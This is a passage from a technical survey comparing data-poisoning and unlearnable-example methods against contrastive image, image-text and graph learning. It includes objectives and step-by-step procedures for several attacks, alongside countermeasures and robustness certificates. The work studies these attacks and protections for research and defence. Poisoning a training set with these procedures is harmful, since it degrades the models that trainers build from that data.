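Greyscale conversion alone accounts for about four-fifths of the improvement in AUE and does nothing for targeted AAP. This fits a known difference between the two kinds of noise. Training on greyscale images undoes most of the damage from error-minimising noise in supervised learning, but in tests by Liu and colleagues it left accuracy at 10.0% under error-maximising noise. Error-minimising noise evidently relies on colour, so it has to change to survive contrastive training, whereas error-maximising noise survives the loss of colour and gains more from being optimised with crops. Yu and colleagues found in 2021 that a shortcut works only if it survives the trainer's preprocessing, and this may explain a good part of AUE's success.

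SimCLR recovered accuracy under AUE and AAP when Wang and colleagues trained the linear classifier on clean images instead of altered ones, as it did under ordinary error-maximising noise. Both attacks therefore seem to leave useful features in the encoder, and a trainer with a small set of clean labelled images would get higher accuracy than the figures below.

### Cost and accuracy compared

Leaving out the contrastive loss saves a lot of computation, because contrastive training needs large batches and many more passes through the data. On one consumer graphics card, Wang and colleagues needed 2.7 hours to make AUE noise for CIFAR-10 and 2.2 hours for AAP. TUE computed on MoCo took 8.5 hours, Transferable Poisoning 16 and Contrastive Poisoning 48. Liu and colleagues used a data-centre card and measured 1.5 hours for targeted AAP, 2.2 for TUE and 15.6 for their own method, Transferable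 Poisoning.

The two groups agree much less about how well the attacks work. The table shows the accuracy (%) of the trainer's best model in each group's tests. Only Liu and colleagues included supervised contrastive learning among the trainer's options.

| Noise | CIFAR-10, Wang | CIFAR-10, Liu | CIFAR-100, Wang | CIFAR-100, Liu |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95.5 | 94.8 | 77.4 | 75.6 |
| Error-maximising, class-targeted | 53.8 | 76.7 | 28.8 | 29.0 |
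| TUE computed on SimCLR | 79.5 | 88.3 | 40.6 | 68.5 |
| TUE computed on MoCo | 60.1 | – | 22.3 | – |
| Transferable Poisoning | 61.8 | 41.7 | 27.0 | 16.5 |
| AUE | 58.6 | 64.8 | 19.2 | 63.2 |
| AAP, targeted | 43.3 | 48.6 | 21.3 | 21.4 |
| AAP, untargeted | 35.5 | 54.5 | – | – |

On both datasets, each group's method does best in its own tests. Wang and colleagues seem to have tested an earlier version of Transferable Poisoning, because they describe it as contrastive noise combined with error-maximising noise. That would explain some of the disagreement. When Liu and colleagues tried that combination, the trainer's best result was 56.5%, not far from 61.8%. The higher figure for untargeted AAP comes from supervised contrastive learning. If that method were excluded, the trainer's best result in the same tests would have been 41.6%.

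The gap for AUE on CIFAR-100 is harder to explain. In the tests by Liu and colleagues, the noise barely lowered contrastive accuracy with SimCLR, from 63.5% to 61.1%. They may have used a weaker augmentation setting than Wang and colleagues did. That would fit their lower supervised accuracy, 3.4% against 6.9% in Wang and colleagues' test, because stronger augmentation makes the noise slightly less effective against supervised training.

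Targeted AAP is the only new attack for which the two groups got similar results on both datasets, so its results are probably the safest guide to what a data owner could expect. Those results put the trainer's accuracy at about 45% on CIFAR-10 and 21% on CIFAR-100.

On CIFAR-10, only untargeted AAP supports Wang and colleagues' claim that their attacks achieve the best worst-case results to date. Self-ensemble protection, an older attack that computes error-maximising noise on several saved versions of the surrogate, scored 42.8%, slightly better than targeted AAP and much better than AUE. Wang and colleagues made untargeted AAP only for CIFAR-10 because the procedure is unstable. Its effect also varied between networks. A supervised ResNet-18 trained on the altered images reached only 29.7% accuracy, but a VGG-19, an older kind of image network, reached 43.5%.

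The strongest results come from datasets with more classes and larger images. On ImageNet-100, AUE limited the trainer's best model to 7.5% accuracy, compared with 77.8% on clean data, and making the noise took about 12 hours on one data-centre GPU. Liu and colleagues report 4.6% for Transferable Poisoning on TinyImageNet, which has 200 classes, and 9.3% on MiniImageNet, which has 100.

These attacks lose much of their effect when a little of the training data is clean. When Wang and colleagues left 5% of CIFAR-10 unaltered, supervised training reached 75.6% accuracy under AUE and 82.1% under targeted AAP.

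Neither group's list of training methods includes countermeasures, although a trainer can adopt one as easily as switch from SimCLR to BYOL. Both groups tested several separately on CIFAR-10. Purifying the images with a diffusion model before supervised training gave 85.0% accuracy under AUE, 88.0% under targeted AAP and 86.6% under untargeted AAP. Adversarial training gave 84.4% under Transferable Poisoning. If the trainer's options include these countermeasures, the trainer's best accuracy against each of the four attacks is between 84% and 88%. Most of the differences in the table then disappear, and untargeted AAP drops from the strongest attack to the third strongest.

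### Poisoning the data for a fixed encoder

Many trainers download a pretrained encoder, freeze its weights and train only a final linear layer on their own labelled data. Noise that works by teaching an encoder bad features can't do so here, because the encoder is frozen.

In *Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks on Pre-trained Feature Extractors*, Lu, Yang and colleagues (2024) asked what an attacker can still do in this case. Their attacker adds new images with ordinary-looking labels, without changing the encoder or the existing data. The attacker is assumed to know the encoder's weights, the clean data and the training procedure. This is a strong assumption but not an unreasonable one, since many people use the same few public encoders.

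Lu and colleagues tried two families of attack. Input-space attacks optimise the pixels of the added images directly. The stronger of the two they tested, gradient cancelling, first picks weights $\hat\omega$ for the final layer that classify badly, then looks for poisoned images that make training stop there. Training stops when the gradients sum to zero, so the attacker wants

$$\nabla_\omega \ell(f(\mu);\hat\omega) + \nabla_\omega \ell(f(\nu);\hat\omega) = 0$$

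where $f$ is the frozen encoder, $\mu$ the clean data and $\nu$ the poisoned data. If the attacker adds 1,500 images to a set of 50,000, each one has to offset the pull of about 33 clean images. The easiest way to do that is with enormous pixel values. In the experiments, the poisoned images had values about 100 times larger than normal and looked like noise.

In a feature-targeted attack, the attacker first picks a bad final layer, then works out which feature vectors would lead training there, and finally searches for images that the encoder turns into those vectors. Lu and colleagues tried two methods for this last step. Decoder inversion uses a second network to turn features back into pictures. Feature matching uses gradient steps to move an image's features towards the target while keeping the image close to a real photograph.

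The table shows how many percentage points of CIFAR-10 accuracy the trainer lost when the attacker added 1,500 images, or 3% of the training set. One encoder was trained with SimCLR on CIFAR-10, and the other with MoCo on ImageNet. Without poison, their final layers reached 89.7% and 93.0% accuracy. TGDA, the other input-space attack, accounts for how the final layer would respond to each change in the poison.

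| Attack | CIFAR-10 encoder | ImageNet encoder |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient cancelling, any pixel values | 29.5 | 39.4 |
| Gradient cancelling, plausible images | 2.5 | 4.4 |
| TGDA, plausible images | 2.2 | 3.3 |
| Decoder inversion | 4.2 | 5.1 |
| Feature matching | 6.3 | 21.5 |
| Feature matching, outliers removed | – | 7.2 |

The large drops depend on images that a simple check would catch. Feature matching seems to do well against the ImageNet encoder largely because about 12% of its images had abnormally large values. Removing those images cut the damage by two-thirds. An attacker who has to get past such a check can therefore expect to lower accuracy by roughly six or seven points. That drop is modest, but larger than the one supervised noise causes when it covers only a small part of a dataset.

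Finding images that produce the poisoned feature vectors is the hard part. When Lu and colleagues inserted the vectors directly into the training data, accuracy fell by 36.6 and 43.0 points, nearly as much as if they had overwritten the final layer.

They also gave the poisoner control over the whole dataset and computed error-minimising noise against the frozen encoder, but accuracy fell only from 89.7% to 82.2% with the CIFAR-10 encoder and from 93.0% to 85.2% with the ImageNet encoder. The accuracy of a network trained from random weights had fallen below 20% under this kind of noise. The drop was probably smaller here because a frozen encoder can't learn a new response to the planted pattern, so the noise has to work through features the encoder already has.

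### Pretrained starting weights

A trainer can also start from a pretrained network and fine-tune all of its weights. The network can then learn the shortcut, and Lu and colleagues found that error-minimising noise did more damage in this case, leaving accuracy at 66% to 69%, compared with about 95% on clean data. That accuracy is still far higher than when training starts from random weights.

In *When Priors Backfire* (ICLR 2026), Li, Xu and colleagues tested this with more kinds of noise. They say they were the first to uncover the weakness, although Lu and colleagues had measured it for one kind of noise two years earlier. Li, Xu and colleagues trained all the weights of an ImageNet-pretrained ResNet-18 on altered CIFAR-10 images. The table compares its clean test accuracy (%) with that of the same network started from random weights. BAIT is their own attack.

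| Noise | Random start | Pretrained start |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 84.1 |
| Error-minimising | 16.4 | 61.8 |
| TUE | 10.7 | 82.7 |
| REM | 15.2 | 74.5 |
| Synthetic patches (Yu and colleagues) | 13.5 | 54.2 |
| GUE (models poisoning as a game with the trainer) | 13.3 | 23.2 |
| BAIT | 10.2 | 14.4 |

TUE, which Ren and colleagues designed to transfer between training methods, was almost useless. GUE seems to be an exception, but its noise left a ResNet-50 with 71.4% accuracy. Even the clean accuracy of 84.1% is low for CIFAR-10. Lu and colleagues reached 95% with their pretrained networks, so a trainer with a better recipe might recover more accuracy than these experiments did.

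Li and colleagues explain the results by the features the network already has when training starts. A network that starts from random weights can learn the planted pattern much more easily than the content of the images, so it learns the pattern and then stops learning. A pretrained network already has features for fur, wheels and wings, and connecting these to the labels is about as easy as learning the pattern.

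They give three pieces of evidence. As they replaced more of the pretrained layers with random ones, the noise steadily regained its effect. With error-minimising noise, the weights of a pretrained network changed about as much during training as they did on clean data, while those of a randomly initialised network hardly changed. Training and test accuracy also rose together, so the pretrained network was learning real content. The first result is the most direct evidence because the experiment changes the pretraining itself.

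Computing the noise on a pretrained surrogate gave little improvement except for REM, where accuracy fell from 74.5% to 56.1%. Accuracy was still 59.8% with error-minimising noise and 82.7% with TUE. Error-minimising noise is poorly suited to a pretrained surrogate because, if the surrogate can already recognise dogs, its loss on dog pictures with dog noise and the label "dog" is low whatever the noise looks like.

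BAIT makes the noise and the content disagree. Each class $j$ has one noise pattern $\delta^j$, and the poisoner solves

$$\min_{\delta}\;\mathbb{E}\;\mathcal{L}\big(f_\theta(x^i+\delta^j),\,y^j\big) \quad \text{s.t.} \quad \theta \in \arg\min_\theta\;\mathbb{E}\;\mathcal{L}\big(f_\theta(x^i+\delta^i),\,y^i\big)$$

where $x^i$ is an image of class $i$ and $j$ is a different class. The inner problem imitates the trainer, who sees dog pictures with dog noise. The outer problem puts ship noise on the dog picture and requires the surrogate to answer "ship". To achieve that, the noise has to be strong enough to override everything the network recognises in the picture. In effect, BAIT optimises the noise to pass the transplant test that Liu, Chen and Zhang used.

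The poisoner updates a copy of the surrogate by one training step, measures the outer loss on that copy, and adjusts the noise through a generator network. The wrong class gets harder in three stages: first the class that the surrogate most easily confuses with the right one, then a random class, and finally the least similar class. Using only the first stage left accuracy at 23.7%, while using all three lowered it to 14.4%.

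BAIT restores most of the lost effect, but not always all of it. On SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, it lowered accuracy from 91.0% to 14.4%. On CIFAR-100, accuracy fell from 55.7% to 20.8%, still far above the 1% expected from guessing. Noise computed on a network pretrained on ImageNet also worked on networks pretrained on other data, leaving CIFAR-10 accuracy at 20.6% after pretraining on CIFAR-100 and 9.8% after pretraining on SVHN.

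BAIT resisted CutMix, Mixup and moderate JPEG compression well. Only the heaviest compression defeated it, raising accuracy from 14.4% to 68.1%, close to the 74.0% that clean images reach after the same compression. Leaving 10% of the images clean brought accuracy to 71.9%, slightly better than the 67.6% from training on those clean images alone. Li and colleagues didn't report tests with adversarial training or purification, and they didn't try subtracting the pattern that images in each class share, which should be easy to find.

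The tests of BAIT cover only supervised trainers. Li and colleagues froze individual layers of the pretrained network but not the whole encoder, the case where Lu and colleagues found error-minimising noise weakest. Neither paper tested AUE, AAP or Transferable Poisoning on a pretrained network, so it isn't clear whether noise made for several training methods would work any better than TUE did.

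## Contrastive learning on image-text pairs and on graphs

The contrastive methods described so far compare two views of the same image. CLIP, which OpenAI introduced in 2021, compares an image with its caption instead. One encoder turns the image into a vector, another encodes the caption, and the InfoNCE loss is low when matching pairs get similar vectors. In a batch of 128 pairs, each image has one correct caption, and the other 127 captions are its negatives. After training, the model can find the caption that best fits an image, or the image that best fits a caption.

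A poisoner of image-text data can alter the image, the caption or both. In *Multimodal Unlearnable Examples* (2024), Liu, Jia and colleagues found that altering the image alone often wasn't enough. Patterns shared by a class can't be used, because captioned photographs have no class labels. Targeted error-maximising noise requires choosing a wrong answer, and there is no obvious wrong caption to choose. That left error-minimising noise and untargeted error-maximising noise, both computed with CLIP's loss.

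The paper attributes the weakness of image noise to the variety of captions. On CIFAR-10, a model has to link the noise to one of ten labels, each shared by 5,000 training images. With captions, it has to link the noise on each image to a different sentence, and the vectors of those sentences are widely scattered. This is harder to learn than a link between a pattern and a label.

### Adding a trigger to the caption

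Their method, multi-step error minimisation (MEM), puts a few extra words in front of each caption and optimises them together with the image noise:

$$\min_{\delta,\,t}\;\mathbb{E}\Big[\min_{f}\;\mathcal{L}\big(f(I+\delta,\;t\oplus T)\big)\Big]$$

Here $I$ is the image, $T$ its caption, $\delta$ the noise and $t$ the added words, called the trigger. The symbol $\oplus$ means joining the trigger to the caption, and $f$ is a surrogate CLIP model. The poisoner repeats three steps until the loss falls below 0.01:

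1. Train the surrogate on the altered pairs.
2. Take gradient steps on the noise to lower the loss, within the usual 8/255 budget. During this step, shuffle the captions in the batch but leave each image with its own trigger, so that the noise learns to match the trigger and not the caption.
3. Improve the trigger, which starts as a repeated "the" or "a". The gradient ranks possible replacement words, as in the word-substitution attack on text, and the poisoner keeps those that give the lowest actual loss.

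Liu, Jia and colleagues trained CLIP models from scratch on three sets of captioned photographs and tested them on clean pairs. In the table, the first number is the percentage of test images for which the model ranked a correct caption in its top ten. The second is the median rank of the correct caption, so a higher number means more damage.

| Training data | Flickr8k | Flickr30k | MS-COCO |
|---|---|---|---|
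| Clean | 22.7 / 58 | 46.5 / 12 | 65.1 / 5 |
| Error-maximising noise | 12.9 / 110 | 36.7 / 26 | 63.8 / 5 |
| Error-minimising noise | 13.8 / 117 | 9.6 / 197 | 1.7 / 1,213 |
| MEM, 3-token trigger | 4.1 / 304 | 3.8 / 412 | 1.7 / 1,705 |
| MEM, 5-token trigger | 3.8 / 308 | 3.9 / 445 | 0.8 / 1,883 |
| Random guessing | 1.2 / 727 | 1.0 / 711 | 0.2 / 3,419 |

They describe the result as nearly half of random guessing, which refers to the median rank. By the top-ten measure, the poisoned models still did three to eight times better than chance.

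The trigger made a large difference on the two smaller datasets but not on MS-COCO, where error-minimising noise on the images did almost as much damage without it. Liu, Jia and colleagues think this is because a larger dataset has more captions that resemble one another. Another possibility is that the MS-COCO model had more time to learn the link, because all the models trained for 32 passes through the data and MS-COCO has about 14 times as many training images as Flickr8k.

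The noise also worked on other networks trained from scratch. When the poisoner computed it with a ResNet-50, the median rank on Flickr30k was 404 for a ResNet-101 and 343 for a ViT-B/32, a transformer that processes an image as a grid of patches.

### Removing the trigger

Readers would notice many of these triggers. One caption in Flickr8k became "And lopez a girl in a pink shirt has jumped into the air." When Liu, Jia and colleagues limited the search to words that were plausible according to BERT, the same caption began "Next, suddenly", and the median rank fell from 304 to 256.

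*T2UE* (Ma, Huang and colleagues, 2025) tested MEM's image noise without the text trigger, to imitate users who don't want to change their captions. On Flickr30k, the model put a correct caption in its top ten for 47.6% of images, compared with 49.3% on clean data. MEM therefore depends almost entirely on the trigger, which a trainer could remove by deleting the first few words of every caption. The image noise was also less effective in this test than ordinary error-minimising noise, probably because the shuffling had made the noise independent of the captions.

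MEM also failed against one pretrained model. Liu, Jia and colleagues took photographs of 200 celebrities, gave the celebrities new names so that CLIP couldn't have learned the matches in pretraining, and fine-tuned OpenAI's released models on the altered pairs. The table shows how often (%) the correct match was in the top ten.

| Model | Before fine-tuning | Clean data | MEM, 3 tokens | MEM, 5 tokens |
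|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 2.6 | 80.7 | 6.7 | 8.7 |
| ResNet-101 | 3.3 | 85.3 | 6.0 | 12.7 |
| ViT-B/32 | 3.0 | 94.0 | 93.3 | 91.3 |

The poisoner had computed the noise with a pretrained ResNet-50. The noise protected the names and faces well against both ResNets, but the ViT-B/32 learned them almost as well as from clean data. The difference in architecture can't fully explain this failure, since MEM did work on a ViT-B/32 trained from scratch. The user can't choose the trainer's model, so the photographs were effectively unprotected.

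### Noise from the caption alone

Most people can't compute this kind of noise on their own devices. They would have to upload private photographs to a service that adds the noise, which would let the service see them. Ma and colleagues avoid this by generating the noise from the caption. The user sends only the caption to the service, then adds the noise to the photograph on their own device.

CLIP's text encoder first turns the caption into a vector. A generator network, adapted from one that draws pictures from descriptions, combines this vector with random numbers and outputs a noise pattern within the 8/255 budget. To train the generator $G$, Ma and colleagues used captioned photographs from MS-COCO and a pretrained CLIP model whose weights stayed fixed:

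$$\min_{G}\;\mathbb{E}\;\mathcal{L}_{\text{InfoNCE}}\big(f_I(I+G(f_T(T),z)),\;f_T(T)\big)$$

Here $f_I$ and $f_T$ are CLIP's image and text encoders, and $z$ contains the random numbers. The loss is low when the noise makes CLIP match any image to the caption. Training the generator requires photographs, but they can be public.

The table shows how often (%) a model trained on the altered data put a correct caption in its top ten. Tiny-MSCOCO is a smaller version of MS-COCO.

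| Training data | Needs the image | Flickr8k | Flickr30k | Tiny-MSCOCO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | – | 17.7 | 49.3 | 33.3 |
| Error-minimising noise | Yes | 7.9 | 5.5 | 3.7 |
| Error-maximising noise | Yes | 14.3 | 39.7 | 7.4 |
| T2UE | No | 11.6 | 18.2 | 7.4 |

T2UE thus gives the owner considerably less protection because it never sees the image, and the loss is greatest on Flickr30k. But it is fast, taking 1.8 hours to make the noise for Flickr30k, compared with 4.4 hours for error-minimising noise and 36.2 for MEM with a three-token trigger. These times exclude training the generator, which happens only once.

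The privacy gain is partial. When faces are paired with names, the user still has to send the caption, which contains the name, to the service unless the generator runs on their own device.

T2UE noise also worked against supervised training, lowering a ResNet-18's accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 90.34% to 13.76% with different noise for each image. CIFAR-10 has no captions, so Ma and colleagues filled in sentence templates. Noise computed from a sentence that describes a dog is close to a class pattern for dogs, which makes the result less surprising. They tested three kinds of augmentation as countermeasures, and none helped the trainer. They didn't report tests with adversarial training, heavy JPEG compression or purification, which work much better on images.

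A trainer could also write new captions with an image-captioning model. Ma and colleagues tested this and concluded that T2UE is robust to it, but their results hardly support that conclusion. On Flickr8k, the top-ten score was 5.4% with clean images and 5.6% with altered ones. On Flickr30k, it was 8.1% with clean images and 3.0% with altered ones. Even the clean models learned very little from these captions, so there was little learning for the noise to prevent. T2UE should survive rewording better than MEM does, because a new caption with the same meaning gets a similar vector. Testing this would require captions good enough to train on.

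More recent work has turned to larger models that answer questions about pictures. The 2026 preprint *To See Is Not to Learn* proposes a way to protect image-text data from being used to fine-tune these models.

### Raising the contrastive loss on a graph

Graph contrastive learning makes two views of a graph by randomly dropping edges and masking (hiding) some node features. A GNN then computes a vector for every node in each view. The two vectors of the same node form the positive pair, and all other nodes in both views are negatives. In Cora, a graph of 2,708 papers, each node has 5,414 negatives.

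The meta-gradient attack and most other edge attacks use labels to decide which edges to flip. *Unsupervised Graph Poisoning Attack via Contrastive Loss Back-propagation* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2022) replaces the classification loss with the contrastive loss, which needs no labels. Its attack, CLGA, looks for edge changes that make this loss as high as possible even after the encoder has trained on the altered graph. Contrastive Poisoning on images instead makes the loss easy to lower.

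1. Train the encoder on the current graph.
2. Make several random pairs of views. For each pair, compute the contrastive loss and follow its gradient back to the two views' adjacency matrices, the tables of which nodes share an edge.
3. Add all these gradients together.
4. Flip the one edge with the largest total whose sign shows that the flip should raise the loss. Then start again, without flipping that edge back.

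Summing the gradients in the third step corrects for the randomness of the views. Suppose random dropping removed an edge from one view. The loss then depends strongly on that edge, but in opposite directions in the two views, with gradients of perhaps −0.6 and 0.5, which add up to only −0.1. Another edge with a gradient of −0.3 in both views totals −0.6, so the attack removes that one first.

CLGA holds the trained weights fixed when it computes the gradients. The same shortcut made Zügner and Günnemann's label-based attack nearly useless. Zhang and colleagues didn't test whether following the weights through training would do more damage. The attack already takes a lot of computation, because changing 10% of Cora's edges requires training the encoder 527 times.

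### Comparison with label-based attacks

Zhang and colleagues trained GCA, a graph contrastive method, on graphs altered by six attacks. Four used labels, including the gradient attacks PGD and MinMax, and two did not. One of the label-free attacks came from *Adversarial Attacks on Node Embeddings via Graph Poisoning* (2019), which targeted an older method based on random walks through the graph. The table shows the accuracy (%) of a simple classifier trained on GCA's vectors, by dataset and share of edges changed. PolBlogs is a network of political blogs.

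| Attack | Uses labels | Cora, 1% | Cora, 10% | Citeseer, 10% | PolBlogs, 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta-gradient | Yes | 75.9 | 61.7 | 29.5 | 80.1 |
| PGD | Yes | 76.8 | 74.0 | 60.6 | 79.9 |
| MinMax | Yes | 76.2 | 61.7 | 56.2 | 79.9 |
| DICE | Yes | 77.1 | 72.4 | 52.5 | 73.9 |
| Random-walk attack | No | 74.9 | 76.7 | 66.1 | 78.9 |
| CLGA | No | 73.2 | 68.1 | 53.7 | 77.3 |

Zhang and colleagues don't report accuracy on the clean graphs, so their table ranks the attacks without showing how much harm each one did. With 10% of edges changed, CLGA was clearly better than the older label-free attack. With 1% of Cora's edges changed, it was the strongest of the six attacks. But the meta-gradient attack was far stronger on Citeseer, and DICE, which uses labels but otherwise picks edges at random, beat CLGA on two of the three graphs at 10%. An attacker who knows the labels may therefore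 do as well with DICE as with CLGA, which takes hundreds of training runs.

CLGA did relatively better at disrupting link prediction. With 10% of Cora's edges changed, it lowered the AUC to 0.842, compared with 0.850 for the meta-gradient attack and 0.859 for DICE. This makes sense, since the contrastive loss doesn't depend on the classes.

The meta-gradient attack was designed against a supervised GCN, but it also badly damaged a contrastive model. On images, noise designed against supervised models usually fails against SimCLR. One likely reason for the difference is that the graph tests are transductive, so the false edges also distort the vectors of the test nodes, regardless of how the encoder was trained.

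*PAGCL* (2023) is another label-free poisoning attack on graph contrastive learning. Like CLGA, it uses gradients from the different views, but it adds fake nodes and alters node features, while CLGA changes only edges. The paper reports that the attack outperformed comparable ones, including some that use labels.

### Supervised noise against GRACE

MUGEN, which makes graph data unlearnable for several tasks, offers a cleaner comparison with images because the test graphs stay unaltered on collections of separate graphs. Liu, Zhao and Liu computed the feature changes with labels and a supervised surrogate, then trained two kinds of model that don't use labels at first. GRACE, a contrastive method, drops edges and masks features, while GraphMAE hides some features and learns to fill them in. The table shows F1 scores on PROTEINS_full with a GCN encoder, and how they change relative to clean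 data and to random noise of the same size.

| Task and training method | Clean score | Change from clean | Change from random noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nodes, supervised | 0.657 | −0.028 | −0.024 |
| Nodes, GRACE | 0.626 | −0.122 | −0.057 |
| Nodes, GraphMAE | 0.600 | −0.097 | −0.093 |
| Graphs, supervised | 0.675 | −0.165 | −0.167 |
| Graphs, GRACE | 0.720 | −0.097 | −0.115 |
| Graphs, GraphMAE | 0.756 | −0.170 | −0.180 |

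On the node task, GRACE's score fell more than that of the supervised model the noise was designed to harm. Just over half of GRACE's loss came from its sensitivity to noise in general, since random noise alone lowered its score by about 0.065. The remaining loss of 0.057 has a standard deviation of 0.036 over three runs, so its size is uncertain. The graph task gives better evidence that the optimised pattern matters, because random noise did no harm there.

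On images, error-minimising noise lowered SimCLR's accuracy by only half a point. The augmentations probably explain part of the difference between images and graphs. Cropping, colour shifts and greyscale conversion change every pixel and can erase a faint pattern. GRACE's augmentations remove some edges and features but leave the remaining features and their noise unchanged. If the pattern covers many features, enough of it survives in both views for the encoder to use.

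The test setup may explain another part of the damage. In MUGEN's setting, the trainer has only altered data, so the final classifier is trained on it too. As with error-maximising noise on SimCLR, the encoder may have kept useful features that the classifier did not use because it relied on the planted pattern. Training the classifier on clean graphs, with the encoder still trained on altered ones, would show how much of the damage is in the encoder. The GRACE test covers one dataset and one kind of encoder, so it is too early to conclude that supervised poisons generally work on graph contrastive learning.

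### Robustness and certificates

Some researchers had hoped that contrastive training would make GNNs harder to attack, since it teaches the encoder to ignore small random changes. *On the Adversarial Robustness of Graph Contrastive Learning Methods* (Guerranti, Yi and colleagues, 2023) tested this with adaptive attacks that changed up to 5% of edges after training. On PROTEINS, a supervised GCN lost 8% of its clean accuracy, while the contrastive methods GraphCL and AD-GCL lost 39% and 64%. On DD, another protein dataset, the GCN lost the most, at 88%, compared with 75% for GraphCL and 62% for AD-GCL. Training with randomly dropped edges evidently does not prepare an encoder well for a deliberate attack. *Towards Robust Graph Contrastive Learning* (2021) had proposed training on adversarial views instead. This improved robustness in preliminary experiments, but had a drawback that the researchers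 hoped to reduce.

Lin, Xiao and colleagues (2023), in *Certifiably Robust Graph Contrastive Learning*, developed what they describe as the first certificate for these methods. Without labels, they can't certify that a predicted class stays the same, so they define robustness by similarity. An encoder $h$ is robust at a node $v$ if, for every altered version $v'$ with up to $k$ added edges,

$$s\big(h(v'),h(v^+)\big) > \max_{v^-}\; s\big(h(v'),h(v^-)\big)$$

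Here $s$ is cosine similarity, $v^+$ is the node's positive and $v^-$ ranges over its negatives. The formula means that the attacker can't make the node more similar to any of its negatives than to its positive. Lin and colleagues also prove that this robustness carries over to later tasks such as classification.

To get the guarantee, the defender makes many copies of the graph, drops each edge with a fixed probability, and takes the most common match. Suppose the probability is 0.95 and an attacker has added ten edges. All ten disappear in $0.95^{10} \approx 60\%$ of the copies, which then look just like copies of the clean graph. If nearly all of those give the right match, it will be the most common one overall. The drawback is that each copy keeps only about 5% of the real edges, so Lin and colleagues also drop edges in the same way when training the encoder.

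On the arXiv citation graph, they certified correct predictions for 43.96% of test nodes against up to ten added edges. The guarantee assumes the encoder was trained on a clean graph and the attacker adds edges only afterwards, so it doesn't cover CLGA, PAGCL or any other attack that poisons the training data.

Voting among models trained on separate subsets of the edges could in principle defend against poisoning here too, if each model had its own separately trained encoder and classifier. But a small subset leaves most nodes without edges, and contrastive training would drop some of the few edges that remain.
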